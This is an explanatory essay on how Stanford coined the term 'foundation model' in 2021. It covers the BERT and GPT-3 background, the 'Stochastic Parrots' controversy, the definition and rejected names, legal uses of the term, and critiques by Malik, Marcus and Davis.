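# The coining of "foundation models" and the 2021 dispute over the term

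## The Stanford report of August 2021 and the earlier argument over language models

A foundation model is an AI model that its developers train once, on a broad body of data, and that they or others then adapt to many different tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. More than a hundred people at Stanford University signed the report, and the university opened a research center on foundation models at the same time. Most of these models were already called "large language models", and critics objected to the new name within days. Some argued that the models were not a foundation for artificial intelligence. Others suspected that the models were being rebranded to separate them from criticism already in print. To understand either objection, readers need to know something about how the models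 work, and to understand the second, they also need to know what happened at Google in the winter of 2020–21.

### BERT, GPT-3 and pretraining

Bommasani and colleagues illustrated the training exercise behind BERT, a language model from Google, with the sentence "I like ___ sprouts", which most English speakers will complete with "Brussels". For *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of text from books and the English Wikipedia and picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model to predict, most of them blanked out. For each prediction the model, a neural network, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares this output with the original token and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable next time. After enough predictions, the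 parameters hold a good deal of information about grammar and which words go together.

This first, general stage is called *pretraining*. The answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and researchers call such training *self-supervised*. Computer-vision researchers had for years pretrained models on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, but the expense of labeling by hand put a practical limit on the method.

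A model that fills gaps is not much use by itself. Suppose a developer wants to sort film reviews into favorable and unfavorable ones. She adds one small output layer to BERT and continues training it on labeled reviews, starting from the pretrained parameters instead of random numbers. This second stage, called *fine-tuning*, produces a separate model for each task from the same pretrained model. It also takes little computation. Devlin and colleagues reported that an hour on one of Google's specialized processors was enough to reproduce their results, which included new records on eleven language tasks.

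Fine-tuning still requires thousands of labeled examples per task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted to remove that requirement. Their model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the larger version of BERT, and was pretrained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. A user gives GPT-3 a task by writing a text, or *prompt*, which may contain an instruction, then perhaps a few dozen worked examples, then one unfinished example. The model completes the unfinished example as it would continue any other text, without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. On a set of trivia questions, which GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, it scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit.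 The last score was a record, even compared with fine-tuned models under the same restriction. GPT-3 did poorly on several tests of reading comprehension and of inference between sentences.

By the middle of 2020, people could adapt a pretrained model by training it further or by giving it written instructions, and writing instructions required no machine-learning skill.

### How the center began

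GPT-3, like BERT, came from a company. Percy Liang, the Stanford computer scientist who became the center's director, recalled in the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode: Percy Liang* (2022) that industry had driven all of these models, and that people at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) were asking what they should do about it and what academia had to offer. Liang had been a skeptic, having spent some years on tests that showed how easily language systems broke. BERT's rising benchmark scores impressed him, but he said, "I would not have started a center based on BERT." GPT-3 changed his mind because it was so much more general-purpose than he had imagined a language model could be.

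The center grew out of a smaller plan. Liang and his colleague Chris Ré wondered why Stanford shouldn't train its own GPT-3. Rishi Bommasani, a doctoral student who joined the effort and later became the report's lead author, described what happened next in Stanford's *Podcast episode: Rishi Bommasani* (2022). The project, called Mistral, started in the winter of 2020–21. The group planned to practice by rebuilding GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, and this took six or seven months. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, trained without trouble. At 355 million, some of the training runs crashed when the values inside the network grew out of control and the model's performance collapsed. The group found that the small version would also have crashed if they had trained it longer. Published papers hardly mentioned the problem. When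 the researchers asked around, they learned that each laboratory had its own fixes and had not written them up.

That experience is decent first-hand evidence for a complaint in Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). The announcement described the engineering skill and computing power for these models as highly concentrated in industry, and noted that developers often did not release even their code and data.

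Copying GPT-3 came to seem too narrow a goal. In spring 2021, Liang talked to people across the university and found economists, lawyers, physicians and philosophers who were already working with such models or wanted to. He asked the people in each area to write one page of their thoughts. Everyone wrote more, and the notes grew into a report of 26 sections.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and the departures from Google

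During the same winter, Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru's departure came first and resulted from a paper on large language models that she and Mitchell had written with Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and others.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models can be too big. They began with environmental harm, citing an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That figure includes a computationally intensive automated search for the best network design, so it overstates the emissions of an ordinary training run. A single run of the smaller BERT model took roughly the energy of a flight across the United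 States. Bender and colleagues also argued that people in the Maldives or Sudan bear the damage of a warming climate while the models mostly serve speakers of English, a point about fairness that does not depend on the larger figure.

They then turned to the training data, arguing that a very large collection of web text is not necessarily varied. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make a collection even less varied. The makers of one widely used collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, which also removed pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document, because nobody can check a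 dataset for such biases without knowing what is in it.

The title comes from Bender and colleagues' argument about meaning. They wrote that a language model's training data contain only the form of language, not what speakers intend or what their words refer to. A model therefore strings together forms from its training data, according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot." ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) Readers supply the meaning themselves, out of habit, and tend to trust fluent text even though no one is accountable for it. Bender and colleagues concluded from this that high scores on tests of language understanding could mislead researchers about which work is worth pursuing, and that extremists could use a model to fill a recruitment forum with posts that seem to come from real people. They asked researchers to weigh the environmental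 impact and financial cost before building anything, to spend money on choosing and documenting data, and to look for approaches other than ever larger models, but they did not call for a ban.

Gebru and Google both confirmed to the press that the company had asked her to withdraw the paper, a request Fortune (2020) reported two days after she left. They disagreed about most other details. On December 2, 2020, Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. He said the paper did not meet Google's standard for publication because it left out too much relevant research, including recent work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased. A reporter obtained the draft for MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*.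 The draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to reduce energy use and bias, which Gebru and her coauthors judged insufficient, so Dean's objection could apply at most to particular omissions. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Google dismissed Mitchell on February 19, 2021. In a statement included in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. A source told Axios that she had been searching her correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination. In either account, the dispute over Gebru's departure led to Mitchell's dismissal, and the paper was at most a remote cause. According to The National, Dean apologized to staff the same day for how he had handled Gebru's departure.

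Bender presented the paper in March 2021 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It lists four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and a note in the acknowledgments says that it had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names at their employer's demand. Bender (2021) listed all seven, including Mitchell, in the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. By that summer, criticism of large language models also reminded many people in the field of what had happened to the critics.

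### The report and the response, August to October 2021

Stanford announced the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and its report on August 18, 2021. According to the announcement, the center had more than 175 researchers in over ten departments, and the report had more than 100 authors and more than 200 pages. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) gave the report's length as 212 pages and counted 32 faculty members and 117 other researchers and students behind the initiative.

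The report has four parts. The first covers the models' capabilities in areas such as language, vision, robotics and reasoning, and the second covers their uses in medicine, law and education. The third and longest covers the technology, from training data to security, and the last covers social effects such as unfairness, misuse, environmental damage and the concentration of economic gains. "Stochastic Parrots" had already discussed much of this, and Bommasani and colleagues cited it on the first page of their introduction. They also conceded there that the technology was not new. Neural networks and self-supervised learning had existed for decades, but the scale had changed.

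Two words sum up why they thought the change mattered. *Emergence* means that a system's behavior arises from training without anyone having built it in. *Homogenization* means that more and more applications come to rest on the same methods, and in the end on the same few models. Bommasani and colleagues traced both through the previous thirty years:

| Stage | What emerges from training | What many applications share |
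|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to perform a task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features of the data that matter for the task | The network's design |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Abilities such as in-context learning | The model itself |

The report gives solid evidence for homogenization. Almost all of the best language systems of 2021 were adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models, and Google's search engine also used BERT. The report's main example of emergence is GPT-3's in-context learning, which it describes as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The claim that it was not anticipated is too strong. OpenAI had already tried the technique on GPT-2, with weak results, and Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to test the hypothesis that it would improve with model size. How much it improved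 did surprise people, including Liang.

The report's central concern is that developers could build thousands of products on one model, and each would inherit defects that nobody knows in advance because the model's abilities emerged instead of being designed. On the day of the launch, Liang said in Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021), "We're building AI infrastructure on a handful of models," and described these as "a shaky foundation."

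The center held a public workshop on August 23 and 24. The agenda from Stanford CRFM (2021) listed critics among the speakers. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley who doubted that language models could be a foundation for AI, sat on a panel on the first day. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, gave one of the four keynote talks on the second day, "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". Many critics still connected the new name to the events at Google. On August 30, Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) quoted Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who saw the name as an attempt to separate the models from Gebru's firing and from earlier criticism.

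The argument spread in September. Marcus and Davis, who disputed that the models were sound enough to be called foundations, had published their article in the online magazine *The Gradient* by September 13, and *Wired* covered the dispute two days later. Stanford published its written answer, *Reflections on Foundation Models* by Bommasani and Liang (2021), on October 18. The same day, the center published a set of invited commentaries on its website, and Bommasani and Liang thanked seven people for writing them. Three of the seven, Malik, Jacob Steinhardt and Su Lin Blodgett, had been panelists at the August workshop; the others were Marcus, Davis, Girish Sastry and Michael Madaio.

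## What "foundation model" means and why Stanford rejected the existing names

Stanford published its definition in several wordings. In the August 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues defined a foundation model as "any model that is trained on broad data at scale" and that developers can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks". By October, Bommasani and Liang had replaced "at scale" with "(generally using self-supervision at scale)", and a revision of the report in July 2022 adopted the change. The invitation to the August workshop, Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Foundation Models* (2021), uses the phrase "raw data" and doesn't mention scale. These differences only affect whether doubtful cases count as foundation models.

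### The definition, clause by clause

"Any model" does not limit the type of network or the subject matter. "Broad data" is the least precise part. Bommasani restated the definition for a Stanford class on the CS224U Podcast in April 2022 and spoke of "quite broad data, for some sense of 'broad'". "Generally" means that self-supervision is usual but not required, and Bommasani told the class that what is usual could change. "Can be adapted" covers both fine-tuning and prompting, and a model can meet this condition even if nobody has adapted it yet. "Downstream" tasks come after pretraining. Stanford did not say how many tasks make a wide range.

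GPT-3 meets every part of this definition, though being "adapted" can involve very little. By Stanford's usage, writing a prompt counts as adapting the model, so anyone who types a question into GPT-3 has adapted it.

CLIP, another of the report's examples, is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions from pairs found on the internet. People wouldn't ordinarily call it a language model, which illustrates why Stanford wanted a wider name.

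Protein models are a little harder to classify. They learn by predicting hidden amino acids in a sequence, much as BERT predicts hidden words, and Bommasani and Liang counted them as foundation models. But their data and tasks all concern proteins, so "broad" must mean broad within a field. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024), a paper about loose claims in language-model research, applies the same reasoning to LLMs. It counts SciBERT as an LLM, though it was pretrained mainly on scientific literature, because researchers use it flexibly for many tasks in that domain.

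Stanford's definition seems to cover word2vec, a Google system from 2013, which Stanford presumably didn't intend. Word2vec learns from unlabeled text to represent each word as a list of numbers, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Rogers and Luccioni put its original training text at over 100 billion tokens, far more than BERT's. Researchers used these lists in many kinds of language systems, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves wrote that the lists "provided the basis for a wide range of NLP models" (NLP is natural language processing). Yet Bommasani and colleagues dated the era of foundation models from the end of 2018. Their definition omits a real difference between the two systems, which is that developers feed word2vec's lists into a separate network but adapt BERT itself.

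Jitendra Malik's own work is another hard case for the definition. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik pointed out that his group's 2014 R-CNN helped pioneer pretraining on ImageNet and then fine-tuning, in its case to find objects in photographs. R-CNN is the adapted model, so the candidate foundation model is the ImageNet network it was built on. That network learned from labeled images, so it wasn't self-supervised, but the August wording doesn't mention self-supervision and the October wording only says "generally". Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledged that vision models pretrained this way transferred to "numerous downstream settings", but treated them as forerunners because the cost of labeling kept the data small. If that is the reason to exclude them, whether a model qualifies depends on how much scale is enough.

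### No threshold of scale

Stanford never gave a figure for scale, and Rogers and Luccioni objected that its definition "makes no attempt to quantify" it. They proposed limiting the narrower term "LLM" to models that represent text and can generate it, are pretrained on at least a billion tokens, and are used for transfer learning, which means applying what a model learned in pretraining to other tasks.

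Rogers and Luccioni chose to set their cutoff by training data instead of parameters partly because of models like tinyBERT. Its developers made it by *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a large one. Rogers and Luccioni gave its size as 4.4 million parameters, against 340 million for BERT, but it learned from the same 3.3 billion tokens, so it counts as an LLM. Word2vec doesn't, because it doesn't generate text by itself. A numerical cutoff makes the boundary clearer, but they admitted that theirs is "necessarily arbitrary". They also accepted the strange consequence that an n-gram model, which is essentially a table of how often short sequences of words occur, qualifies as an LLM if someone compiles it from a collection as large as Google Books.

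Under Stanford's definition, tinyBERT qualifies if "scale" refers to data, but is a doubtful case if it refers to model size. Stanford has since leaned toward size. *What are Foundation Models?*, an entry in Stanford HAI's current glossary, mentions "typically billions of parameters", which makes BERT, the first example in the 2021 report, an atypical foundation model.

In the CS224U Podcast, Bommasani suggested that a shift in how people think about AI, or in how they work on it, might characterize foundation models as well as the technical description does, or better. The report similarly says that self-supervised language modeling was a "subarea" of language research before 2019 and a "substrate" afterwards, because using BERT had become normal. This explains why BERT seemed like the start of something, but it doesn't resolve the borderline cases, since the report also says that pretraining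 on labeled collections such as ImageNet had been common practice "for at least a decade". Some models are clear examples of the definition, but borderline ones fit it to varying degrees.

### The rejected names

Bommasani and colleagues explained their choice of name in a short section of the August report. Bommasani and Liang explained it again in October, giving slightly different reasons.

| Name | Objection in August 2021 | Objection in October 2021 |
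|---|---|---|
| (Large) language model | Too narrow, since the models go well beyond language | The same |
| Pretrained model | Captures part of the technique, but not the importance of the change in a way that outsiders can grasp | Suggests that everything noteworthy happens after pretraining |
| Self-supervised model | The same as for "pretrained" | Too specific to the training objective |
| General-purpose or multi-purpose model | Misses that the models are unfinished and need adaptation | None ("multi-purpose" appears in a list of candidates) |
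| Task-agnostic model | Describes the training, but misses what follows for applications | None (appears in the same list) |

The objection to "language model" is the most convincing, because it concerns which models the name covers. Bommasani compared these models to deep learning, which most people associate with its early successes in computer vision but which soon spread to everything else. He expected these models to become part of machine learning in general in the same way. People have since come to use "language model" somewhat more broadly. Rogers and Luccioni were content to call GPT-4 an LLM although it accepts images, as long as it produces text. Even this broader use doesn't cover protein models.

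The case against "pretrained model" is weaker. The prefix already implies a later stage, which Stanford found missing in "general-purpose". The October objection is that the word puts too much emphasis on that later stage. Both complaints can be fair if Stanford wanted a name that marked the model as both incomplete and important, but it is hard for one adjective to do both. Stanford could have argued more simply that "pretrained" doesn't single out anything new, since the ImageNet network that R-CNN was built on was also pretrained. But Stanford's own definition has trouble excluding that network too.

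In October, Bommasani and Liang added that most of the terms "did not convey the care" with which they thought people should build the models. No purely descriptive name could convey that. They still suggested keeping "LLM" for language models where size matters, "pretrained" when discussing adaptation, and "self-supervised" when discussing the training method.

The center chose the replacement after several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidate names in which everyone there had a say. "Foundation model" was not everyone's favorite. Besides "multi-purpose" and "task-agnostic", Bommasani and Liang listed "base model", "broadbase model", "inframodel", "platform model", "polymodel", "pluripotent model", "generalist model" and "universal model". In biology, "pluripotent" describes stem cells that can develop into many kinds of tissue. It conveys both incompleteness and range, arguably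 better than "foundation" does, but it would have puzzled the outsiders whom the name was supposed to help. "Inframodel" presumably came from "infrastructure". Bommasani and Liang don't explain in their post why any particular candidate lost, including "base model", which means nearly the same thing as "foundation model".

### What kind of foundation

People can mean at least three things by calling something a foundation, and much of the later argument came from confusing them.

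Stanford used "foundation" mainly to mean an unfinished base, like that of a house, which has to be built on before anyone can live there. Bommasani and colleagues called the models "unfinished intermediate objects" and wrote that a foundation model is the common basis for many task-specific models.

Stanford also meant "foundation" as a warning, because a bad foundation brings down whatever stands on it. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they chose the word "to communicate the gravity of these models", that badly built foundations are "a recipe for disaster", and that they could not yet tell whether these models were trustworthy foundations. In October, Bommasani and Liang repeated what Liang had said on the day of the launch, that the existing models were shaky foundations.

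Finally, a foundation may be the basis of a whole subject, as axioms are for geometry. Malik took the name in this sense, as a claim that language models could be the basis for AI research in general. He rejected the claim but allowed that Stanford might not have intended it. In October, Bommasani and Liang replied that they "neither claim nor believe" that the models alone are the foundation of AI, and they quoted the August report, which calls a foundation model "only one component" of an AI system. Their reply is a clear denial, but the passage they quoted is not, because it is about products, in which a model works alongside filters, hand-written rules and other parts. A model could be one part of every product and still be the basis of the field.

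The grammar of the name makes it easy to misunderstand. A language model is a model of language, but "foundation model" doesn't indicate what the model is a foundation for. Stanford meant a foundation for applications, but readers who had just seen a 200-page report about the future of AI could easily assume it meant a foundation for AI.

Bommasani and Liang avoided "foundational" because they thought it implied that the models provide fundamental principles. They observed that people speak of shaky foundations, whereas "shaky and foundational" sounds wrong. "Foundation model" is also an ordinary compound of two nouns, like "language model". The distinction is sound but too fine for everyday use, and they conceded that many people found "foundational model" more natural. In the CS224U Podcast, recorded at Stanford six months later, the host said "foundational models" when reading a student's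 question to Bommasani.

### The "paradigm shift"

In October, Bommasani and Liang said the name describes the function the models serve. The August report gave it a more ambitious purpose. It opens with the claim that AI "is undergoing a paradigm shift", and according to its section on naming, the new term is meant to describe that shift "adequately and accessibly" to people outside machine learning. The workshop invitation called the shift "sweeping". "Paradigm shift" is Thomas Kuhn's phrase for a change in the basic assumptions and methods of a science, so the report was making a claim about the direction of a whole field.

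Stanford's reasons for rejecting the old names confirm that it wanted more than a label for a function. Bommasani and colleagues turned down "pretrained" and "self-supervised" in August because those words fail to convey how significant the change is, and a name that conveys significance includes a judgment. It also included a forecast, since "foundation model" would have looked silly if the whole approach had fizzled out by 2023, while a name that merely described a function would still have fit. They had good evidence of a change in language research and early signs of one elsewhere. Bommasani recalled in the CS224U Podcast that his adviser, Dan Jurafsky, had remarked that the project was unusual because scientists who write up a paradigm at all tend to do so at the end.

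Stanford's wish for an accessible name was reasonable, because lawyers, doctors and legislators had to talk about these models and "self-supervised" would not have helped them much. But choosing a word for the impression it would make left Stanford open to the complaint that it was rebranding models that already had a name.

### Whether "unfinished" fits the models of 2026

In 2021, GPT-3 could fairly be called "unfinished" because a developer who wanted to build a product with it had to write the prompts and add safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues expected this work to happen after pretraining, perhaps at a different company.

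Bommasani and Liang wrote that a foundation needs "(possibly substantial) subsequent building to be useful". This is still true of a base model fresh from pretraining, but not of the models that most people use. The companies that pretrain the leading models now do much of that building themselves, by training the models further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. People then use the result to write or to program, with no other developer in between.

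Stanford could argue that a chatbot is a product and the model only a part of it, a distinction the report drew from the start. It could also argue that a finished model can still be a base for something else. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that OpenAI could train a foundation model such as Codex, which writes computer code, by starting from GPT-3. An adapted model can therefore be a foundation model too, and businesses today build their own products on the same models that the public chats with. This second argument justifies "foundation" in the sense of something that supports other things. It is a weaker defense of calling the models "unfinished", and it removes most of the reason for rejecting "general-purpose", the word that European legislators eventually preferred.

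### The term in law

The European Union came close to writing Stanford's term into its AI Act. A European Parliament draft, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), defines a "foundational model", although Stanford had avoided the word "foundational", and sometimes uses "foundation model" instead. The draft expressly allows for supervised training, which would admit something like Malik's ImageNet network, and excludes "simple multi-purpose AI systems".

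In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that used Stanford's spelling, "foundation model". The definition keeps "broad data at scale" and adaptability to many tasks, but it also brings in the developer's intention by adding that the model "is designed for generality of output". A model that was widely useful by accident would meet Stanford's definition but not Parliament's. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023) quoted a new recital (an explanatory passage in the law) on the difference between models and systems, which states that developers can reuse each foundation model in "countless" downstream systems.

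The final Act of June 2024 regulates the "general-purpose AI model" instead. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems. This definition replaces adaptation with competence. Chatbots fit the Act's separate term "general-purpose AI system", which covers systems that are built on such a model and suited to "direct use" as well as to integration in other systems.

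Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* treats the Act's term as equivalent to "foundation model" and gives BERT as an example, but the two terms are only roughly equivalent. According to a recital that the European Commission quotes in its guidance, models should count as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training. BERT has about a third of a billion parameters. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also use a threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explained that anyone who distills a model from one above that threshold must include the computation used to train the original. A modern counterpart of tinyBERT could therefore fall under the law however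 small it was.

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) adopted Stanford's term in defining a "dual-use foundation model". This was a model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, that had "at least tens of billions of parameters" and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to perform such tasks, and it applied regardless of any safeguards for end users. It therefore treated adaptability only as a hazard, whereas Stanford had seen it as both useful and risky. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2026 order created a category of "covered frontier models".

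California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, uses both "foundation model" and "frontier model". It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament had adopted almost exactly this wording in 2023, but the final AI Act left it out. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law applies to developers of frontier models, which are foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That threshold is a thousand times the European figure. A model anywhere near it will almost certainly have broad data and many uses, so in practice a Californian developer needs to check only how many operations the training took.

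## Whether the models deserve the word "foundation": Malik, Marcus and Davis

At the August 2021 workshop, Jitendra Malik said he would be strongly critical of language models "as the foundation of AI". He objected to what the models learn from. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, quoted him as saying, "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever." Marcus and Davis also rejected the name, arguing that the models fail too often for anyone to build on them.

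### Malik's argument from embodiment

Malik gave his reasons in his October commentary, beginning with the *embodiment hypothesis*, which he described as widely held in cognitive science. He quoted Smith and Gasser's version: "intelligence emerges in the interaction of an agent with an environment". A baby handles objects and watches faces long before it can speak. By the time it learns words, it knows something about the things they refer to. So language builds on perception and action, along with a rough sense of physics and some idea of what other people are thinking. A large language model learns from language alone. Researchers call the connection between words and the world *grounding*, and Malik said that the models float in the air because they lack it.

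Bender and colleagues had already argued that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. Malik's version is easier to test because he used it to predict that neglecting many of these components is unlikely to lead to "wide" AI, as opposed to AI that works in narrow settings.

He was much milder in writing than he had been at the workshop. He liked "the core idea of training big generic models" and then fine-tuning them. He called the castles "quite useful" and thought it made sense for Google, Facebook or Microsoft to invest in them. He objected to the "strong claim" that LLMs provide a template for all AI research. Since Stanford denied making that claim, the two sides had little left to dispute about the name, though they could still disagree about the prediction.

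### Images, video and a talk about castles

Bommasani and Liang accepted that grounding matters and quoted Malik's list of missing components with approval. They replied that foundation models can be grounded, and that some already were. They added that foundation models are not just large language models. Besides CLIP, they pointed to MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos and transcripts of the speech in them, and PIGLeT, which joined a pretrained language model to a second neural network that models physical dynamics, roughly what happens to objects when someone acts on them.

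This is a good answer to the complaint that the models have only text, but a weaker one to the rest of Malik's list, which includes interaction and "acting in a physical 4D world". CLIP was trained on pictures that people had taken and captioned, and it doesn't act in the physical world. Marcus and Davis mentioned CLIP, without naming it, as a model that mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it.

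Liang returned to the subject in April 2022 at the Santa Fe Institute, in a talk called "Are Foundation Models Castles in the Air?" According to *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), he acknowledged that people learn from several senses at once, from actions and their consequences, and from data that their own activity produces. He wanted to know how much a model loses without each of these, and he had two reasons to think the loss might be small. Blind children often learn to use color words surprisingly well. And when researchers labeled the actions in sequences of images, such as someone making a peanut butter sandwich, the models learned to predict the sequences faster but not much better.

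A blind child can touch things, move around and talk to people, so the example is not a very close parallel to a model trained on text. It suggests that language can fill one gap in a mind with plenty of other grounding, but in the model, language has to fill every gap.

Millhouse and colleagues found it unclear what Liang would count as merely scaling up. Adding data such as images and sound seemed to them different in kind from scaling up, and Liang was willing to imagine a foundation model as part of a robot's control system. They thought that if the models needed changes like that, the people who had insisted on embodiment would seem to have been right.

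Malik had quoted Linda Smith's work with Gasser. Smith spoke at the same workshop and took a stricter view. She emphasized that infants shape their own data by choosing what to pick up and look at. Several participants proposed recording what infants see and hear and training a model on the recordings. Smith thought this might be effective, but doubted that the resulting system would have an infant's general capacity for learning.

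### What happened with robots

Robots offer the most direct test of these views. In July 2023 Google announced a robot model, RT-2. Google had trained a multimodal LLM (one that handles images as well as text) to produce robot actions directly, as Lee (2026) explained in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Lee considers this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. By September 2026 Google was putting its Gemini model into humanoid robots, as Adam Rogers (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*. These robots learned language before movement, the reverse of the order in which babies learn them.

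Malik's own group later applied the training method of language models to robot movement instead of text. In *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction*, Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues (2024), with Malik as the last author, trained a network to predict the next item in a sequence of sensor readings and movements, a task they described as "akin to predicting the next word in language". The sequences came from simulations, motion capture and YouTube videos of people. The videos contain no record of the motor commands, so the researchers designed the training to work with incomplete sequences. Using the trained model, a full-sized humanoid robot walked in San Francisco without further training. The method worked in the real world with only 27 hours of walking data, and the robot could follow commands that were absent from its training, such as walking backward.

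The result is striking because Malik had questioned whether LLMs were a template for AI research, and his group then used that template. A walking controller isn't a foundation model by Stanford's definition, since it has neither broad data nor a wide range of uses. But the result suggests that Malik was right about the data robots need and Stanford about how far the method would spread.

Other roboticists agree with Malik about the data. A Harvard group led by Yilun Du has built a robot model on video generation. In the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, Du explained, "Language didn't teach us how to interact in the physical world." The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that adding human video to robot data nearly doubled performance in situations that only the human video covered, but only once the pretraining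 was diverse enough. *Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that learned from first-person video, instructions and tactile readings, and outperformed comparison systems that lacked either touch or pretraining. Much of this data comes from other people's hands, however, so it gives less support to Smith's stricter view that the learner has to do its own exploring.

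Robots are still not dependable. In the abstract for a February 2026 seminar at Carnegie Mellon University, *Robot Learning, With Inspiration From Child Development*, Malik wrote that for robots to become ubiquitous, researchers need to "solve" walking, navigation and manipulation "at sufficient reliability in widely varying environments". The Stanford Robotics Center held a panel on the same problem, *From Foundation Models to Working Robots*, which discussed how to get from impressive demonstrations to reliable use in homes and hospitals.

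Models that learned mostly from text and images can now write software and prove theorems, so Malik's remark that LLMs had shown their power only in "narrow" settings is out of date. His prediction has held up much better for physical work than for work at a computer.

### Marcus and Davis on reliability

Marcus and Davis argued that a foundation for AI should be as dependable as the software that other programs are built on. A web browser, for example, could not exist if its developer couldn't count on the operating system to store and retrieve files "with essentially perfect reliability". A foundation for AI should be just as reliable at absorbing and using new information, reasoning from one point to another, and interpreting what people tell it. The existing models did these things only some of the time and failed erratically, so Marcus and Davis considered the name misleading.

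Their best-known evidence is a short story that they gave GPT-3 to complete. In it, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks all right, but you have a cold and can't smell it. You are very thirsty. The prompt broke off at "so you", and GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 has no idea what grape juice is or what it means to be dead.

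A skeptic might give this example little weight, with some reason. The cold and the failed sniff are details a writer would put into a story about poison, and GPT-3 was trained to continue texts plausibly, not to give advice about drinks. Marcus and Davis also misdescribed the model when they referred to its "database of 175 billion words". GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Lee gives its training text as 300 billion tokens.

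The linguist Allyson Ettinger had found a clearer failure in BERT, which completed both "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" with "bird", ignoring the word that reverses the sentence's meaning. Marcus and Davis also cited a test of GPT-3 as a medical adviser, in which it told a simulated patient that he should kill himself. They then asked how a foundation model could work out what 1,256 Indian rupees are worth in Danish kroner. Apple's voice assistant, Siri, looks up the exchange rate in a database and multiplies. Foundation models, they wrote, were "lousy at arithmetic" and had "no natural way to interface with databases".

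They then named seven things that they considered indispensable:

| Requirement | Marcus and Davis's illustration |
|---|---|
| A running model of the world | A household robot keeps track of what is in the house |
| Reusable knowledge | Most people in Warsaw speak Polish, so Lech from Warsaw probably does |
| Reasoning about how things are related | A system watching a video realizes that someone mixed two juices and drank them |
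| Compositionality (understanding wholes through their parts) | A woman who came down a mountain with a diamond now presumably has one |
| Common sense | A basic grasp of time, space and causality |
| Reasoning about what one knows | A harmless mixture is unlikely to kill the person who drinks it |
| Human values | A medical chatbot does not recommend suicide |

An operating system has none of these, including common sense and values, yet people build on it. Marcus and Davis started with Stanford's meaning, a foundation for applications, but ended up specifying general intelligence, which Stanford had not claimed for its models. The demand for reliability applies to Stanford's models either way, but the seven requirements are relevant only if the models are supposed to be the foundation of AI as a whole.

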